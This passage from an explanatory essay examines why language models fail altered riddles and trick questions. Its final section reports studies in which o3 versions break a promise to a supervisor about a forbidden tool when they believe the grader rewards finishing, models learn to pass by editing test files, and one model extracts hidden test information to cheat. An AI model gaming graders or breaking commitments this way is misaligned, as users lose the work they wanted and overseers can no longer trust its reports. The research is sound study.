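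The prompt also told models to choose a letter. When Góral and colleagues left out that instruction, models objected more often, and asking them to reason first helped a great deal. Much of the failure therefore looks like obedience, since a model that can add but replies "A" as instructed may not have misread the sum.

Another possibility, which *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes, is that the model picks whichever option is closest to being right. Asking the model two sums with the same answer options could test this. If it picks 1 over 4 for 0 + 0 because 1 is closer, it should switch to 4 for 2 + 3. If it picks the same option for both sums, its choice doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

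Closeness can't explain every case. When Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one of the nouns, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused.

### Irrelevant details and unclear intent

Real prompts often contain facts that don't affect the answer. Someone who asks about Natalia's clips might mention that each one costs 3 dollars. The total is still 72 clips, but a model that has learned to use every number will multiply by 3 and answer 216.

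The details that misled models in Li and colleagues' tests were of a kind that usually matters, so adding random sentences to a question is a weak test. A tester who adds only obviously pointless sentences will overestimate the model's reading comprehension.

When a user's intent is unclear, the prompt can be read in several ways. A user who asks a model to "make the tests pass" almost certainly wants working software, although deleting the tests would also satisfy the literal request. Someone who asks for a short summary may want one sentence or one page. A training question with a single reference answer rewards the model for choosing the reading that the question's writer had in mind.

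Reading more literally isn't a general solution. When Yan and colleagues told models to follow the exact wording, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording. Asked whether a game was fair, for example, a model would question the definition of fairness and give no definite answer. People who ask this usually want to know whether both players have the same chance of winning.

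### Could the model be assuming a mistake?

A sensible reader also corrects obvious errors. If a familiar problem contains one odd word, the user may have mistyped it, and solving the usual version could be the most helpful response. Similarly, someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday seems to be hinting at a puzzle. On this view, many of the failures above are reasonable guesses about what the user meant.

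Fascendini and colleagues answer a version of this objection. They argue that even if most problems that look like riddles do contain a trick, a model that relies on this is still not checking whether the problem it is given needs one. That is fair if the model never registered the change. But a reader who notices "Monday", concludes that it must be a slip and answers the original riddle has checked the content and then judged what the writer meant.

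The memory results can't show which of these happened. A person who knows a riddle by heart is more likely to suspect that an altered version is a misquotation, so better recall could lower accuracy on that version under either explanation.

A better test gives the model evidence that the change is deliberate. A model that had assumed a typing error should then answer the question as written, while one that follows the familiar wording should answer as before. RoR-Bench includes an instruction saying that the problem is correct. Across all the models, this instruction recovered only about 5 of the 52 points lost on the altered problems. For o1 it recovered 11 of 56, so assumed typing errors may account for about a fifth of that model's losses.

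In a stronger test, Yan and colleagues showed the model the original problem and its solution, then asked the altered version with the same instruction. With both versions in the prompt, the change is hard to mistake for a typing error. OpenAI's o1 solved 49% of the altered problems, up from 30%, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 29%, up from 23%. Both were still far below their 86% on the originals. For these models, then, suspected typing errors explain some of the failures but probably not most.

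This test has a weakness, because a worked solution just above the question could be another cue to copy. A cleaner version would build the evidence into the problem. The two cars could drive apart, one towards the north coast and the other towards the south, and a passenger could say that they won't see the other car again. Each added fact makes a typing error less likely, so a charitable reader should switch to the literal answer at some point. If a model still calculates a meeting time after all of these facts, it isn't correcting a typing error by the user.

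The model can also help by stating its assumption. A response that includes "I assume you meant towards each other" shows that the model noticed the change and lets the user correct the assumption. If the model solves the usual version without comment, the user can't tell whether it guessed what they meant or missed the changed word, and may act on the wrong answer in either case.

### Fixed habits or pursuit of the grader's approval

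The faults described so far look like habits that persist outside the conditions that rewarded them. In 2026, researchers and users of the newest models disagreed about whether this description is right. Training might instead leave a model with a flexible tendency to work out what a grader would reward and provide it.

A model acting out of habit keeps behaving the same way even when it has good evidence that the habit no longer serves any purpose, whereas a model that pursues approval changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change.

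Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this by changing the model's beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what different parties prefer. One copy's documents might describe a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another, while a second copy's documents would reverse these preferences. The documents never described a model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

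Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The researchers compared how often the two copies behaved in a given way:

gap = *R*(grader wants it, other party doesn't) − *R*(other party wants it, grader doesn't)

Here *R* is the rate of the behaviour. If the model acts from a fixed habit, the two rates are equal and the gap is 0. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the other party. For coding style, the researchers used a version based on log-odds, because a rate already close to 0 or 100% has little room to change.

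In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without it. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
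|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents, so the first set didn't teach it to lie. The large change came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty, and it happened even though the same documents said OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished.

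Coding style showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's preferences gained influence as training went on. The gaps changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either group and European law. This counts against the idea that later versions simply absorbed documents better.

A further experiment used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. The documents never mentioned test files, so a fixed habit of editing them can't explain the difference. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

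The case for habits comes mainly from ordinary use. Most conversations have no hidden score, and a model that treated every request as an exam would waste much of its effort looking for one. Yet people find these models useful for open-ended work such as planning a program. The faults people complain about often look rigid. A model may keep using a stock phrase after the user has asked it to stop, and may even agree that the phrase is annoying. A model pursuing that user's approval would drop the phrase. The advice to walk to the car wash also fits, because it is hard to imagine a grader who would want it.

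Training could produce both a habit of using one trick and the ability to work out what a particular grader will check. The habit is enough if the trick passes the grader in nearly every episode, because the model then has no need to learn when the trick works. But if the reward depends on the details of each task, as it does when every programming exercise has different tests, the model earns more reward by working out what will be checked.

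Those who favour the second account argue that good behaviour in ordinary conversation is compatible with pursuing approval. Developers can also reward helpful conversation, using a grader with a long list of criteria, and the easiest way to satisfy such a grader may be to do what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation of a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by the research organisation METR. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

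But that evaluation consisted of scored tasks, so it doesn't show what the model does when there is no score. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of prompt but not another. Their evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the versions they tested had no safety training. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

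The two accounts could both be partly right. A model could pursue the grader's approval on prompts that resemble training exercises and rely on a mixture of habits and careful reading elsewhere. One test would be to give a model the same programming task twice, once as a request from a colleague and once as an exercise with a visible score. If the model looks for loopholes only in the exercise, the framing affects this behavior more than the task does.

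For the claim about surface matching, it matters which account is right, because the two faults respond differently to a paired test.

| | A relevant fact in the question changes | Only the model's belief about the grader changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Same answer | Same answer |
| Pursuit of approval | Different answer, if the grader would check that fact | Different answer |
| Genuine reading | Different answer | Same answer |

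A model that seeks the grader's approval may read the question closely, so it can pass ordinary paired tests and still fail the user when the grader's criteria differ from the user's needs. Such a model is also harder to correct than one with a fixed habit. Adding altered riddles, incomplete problems and irrelevant prices to the training set makes the fixed habit lose rewards, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will accept on the new questions keeps earning them.
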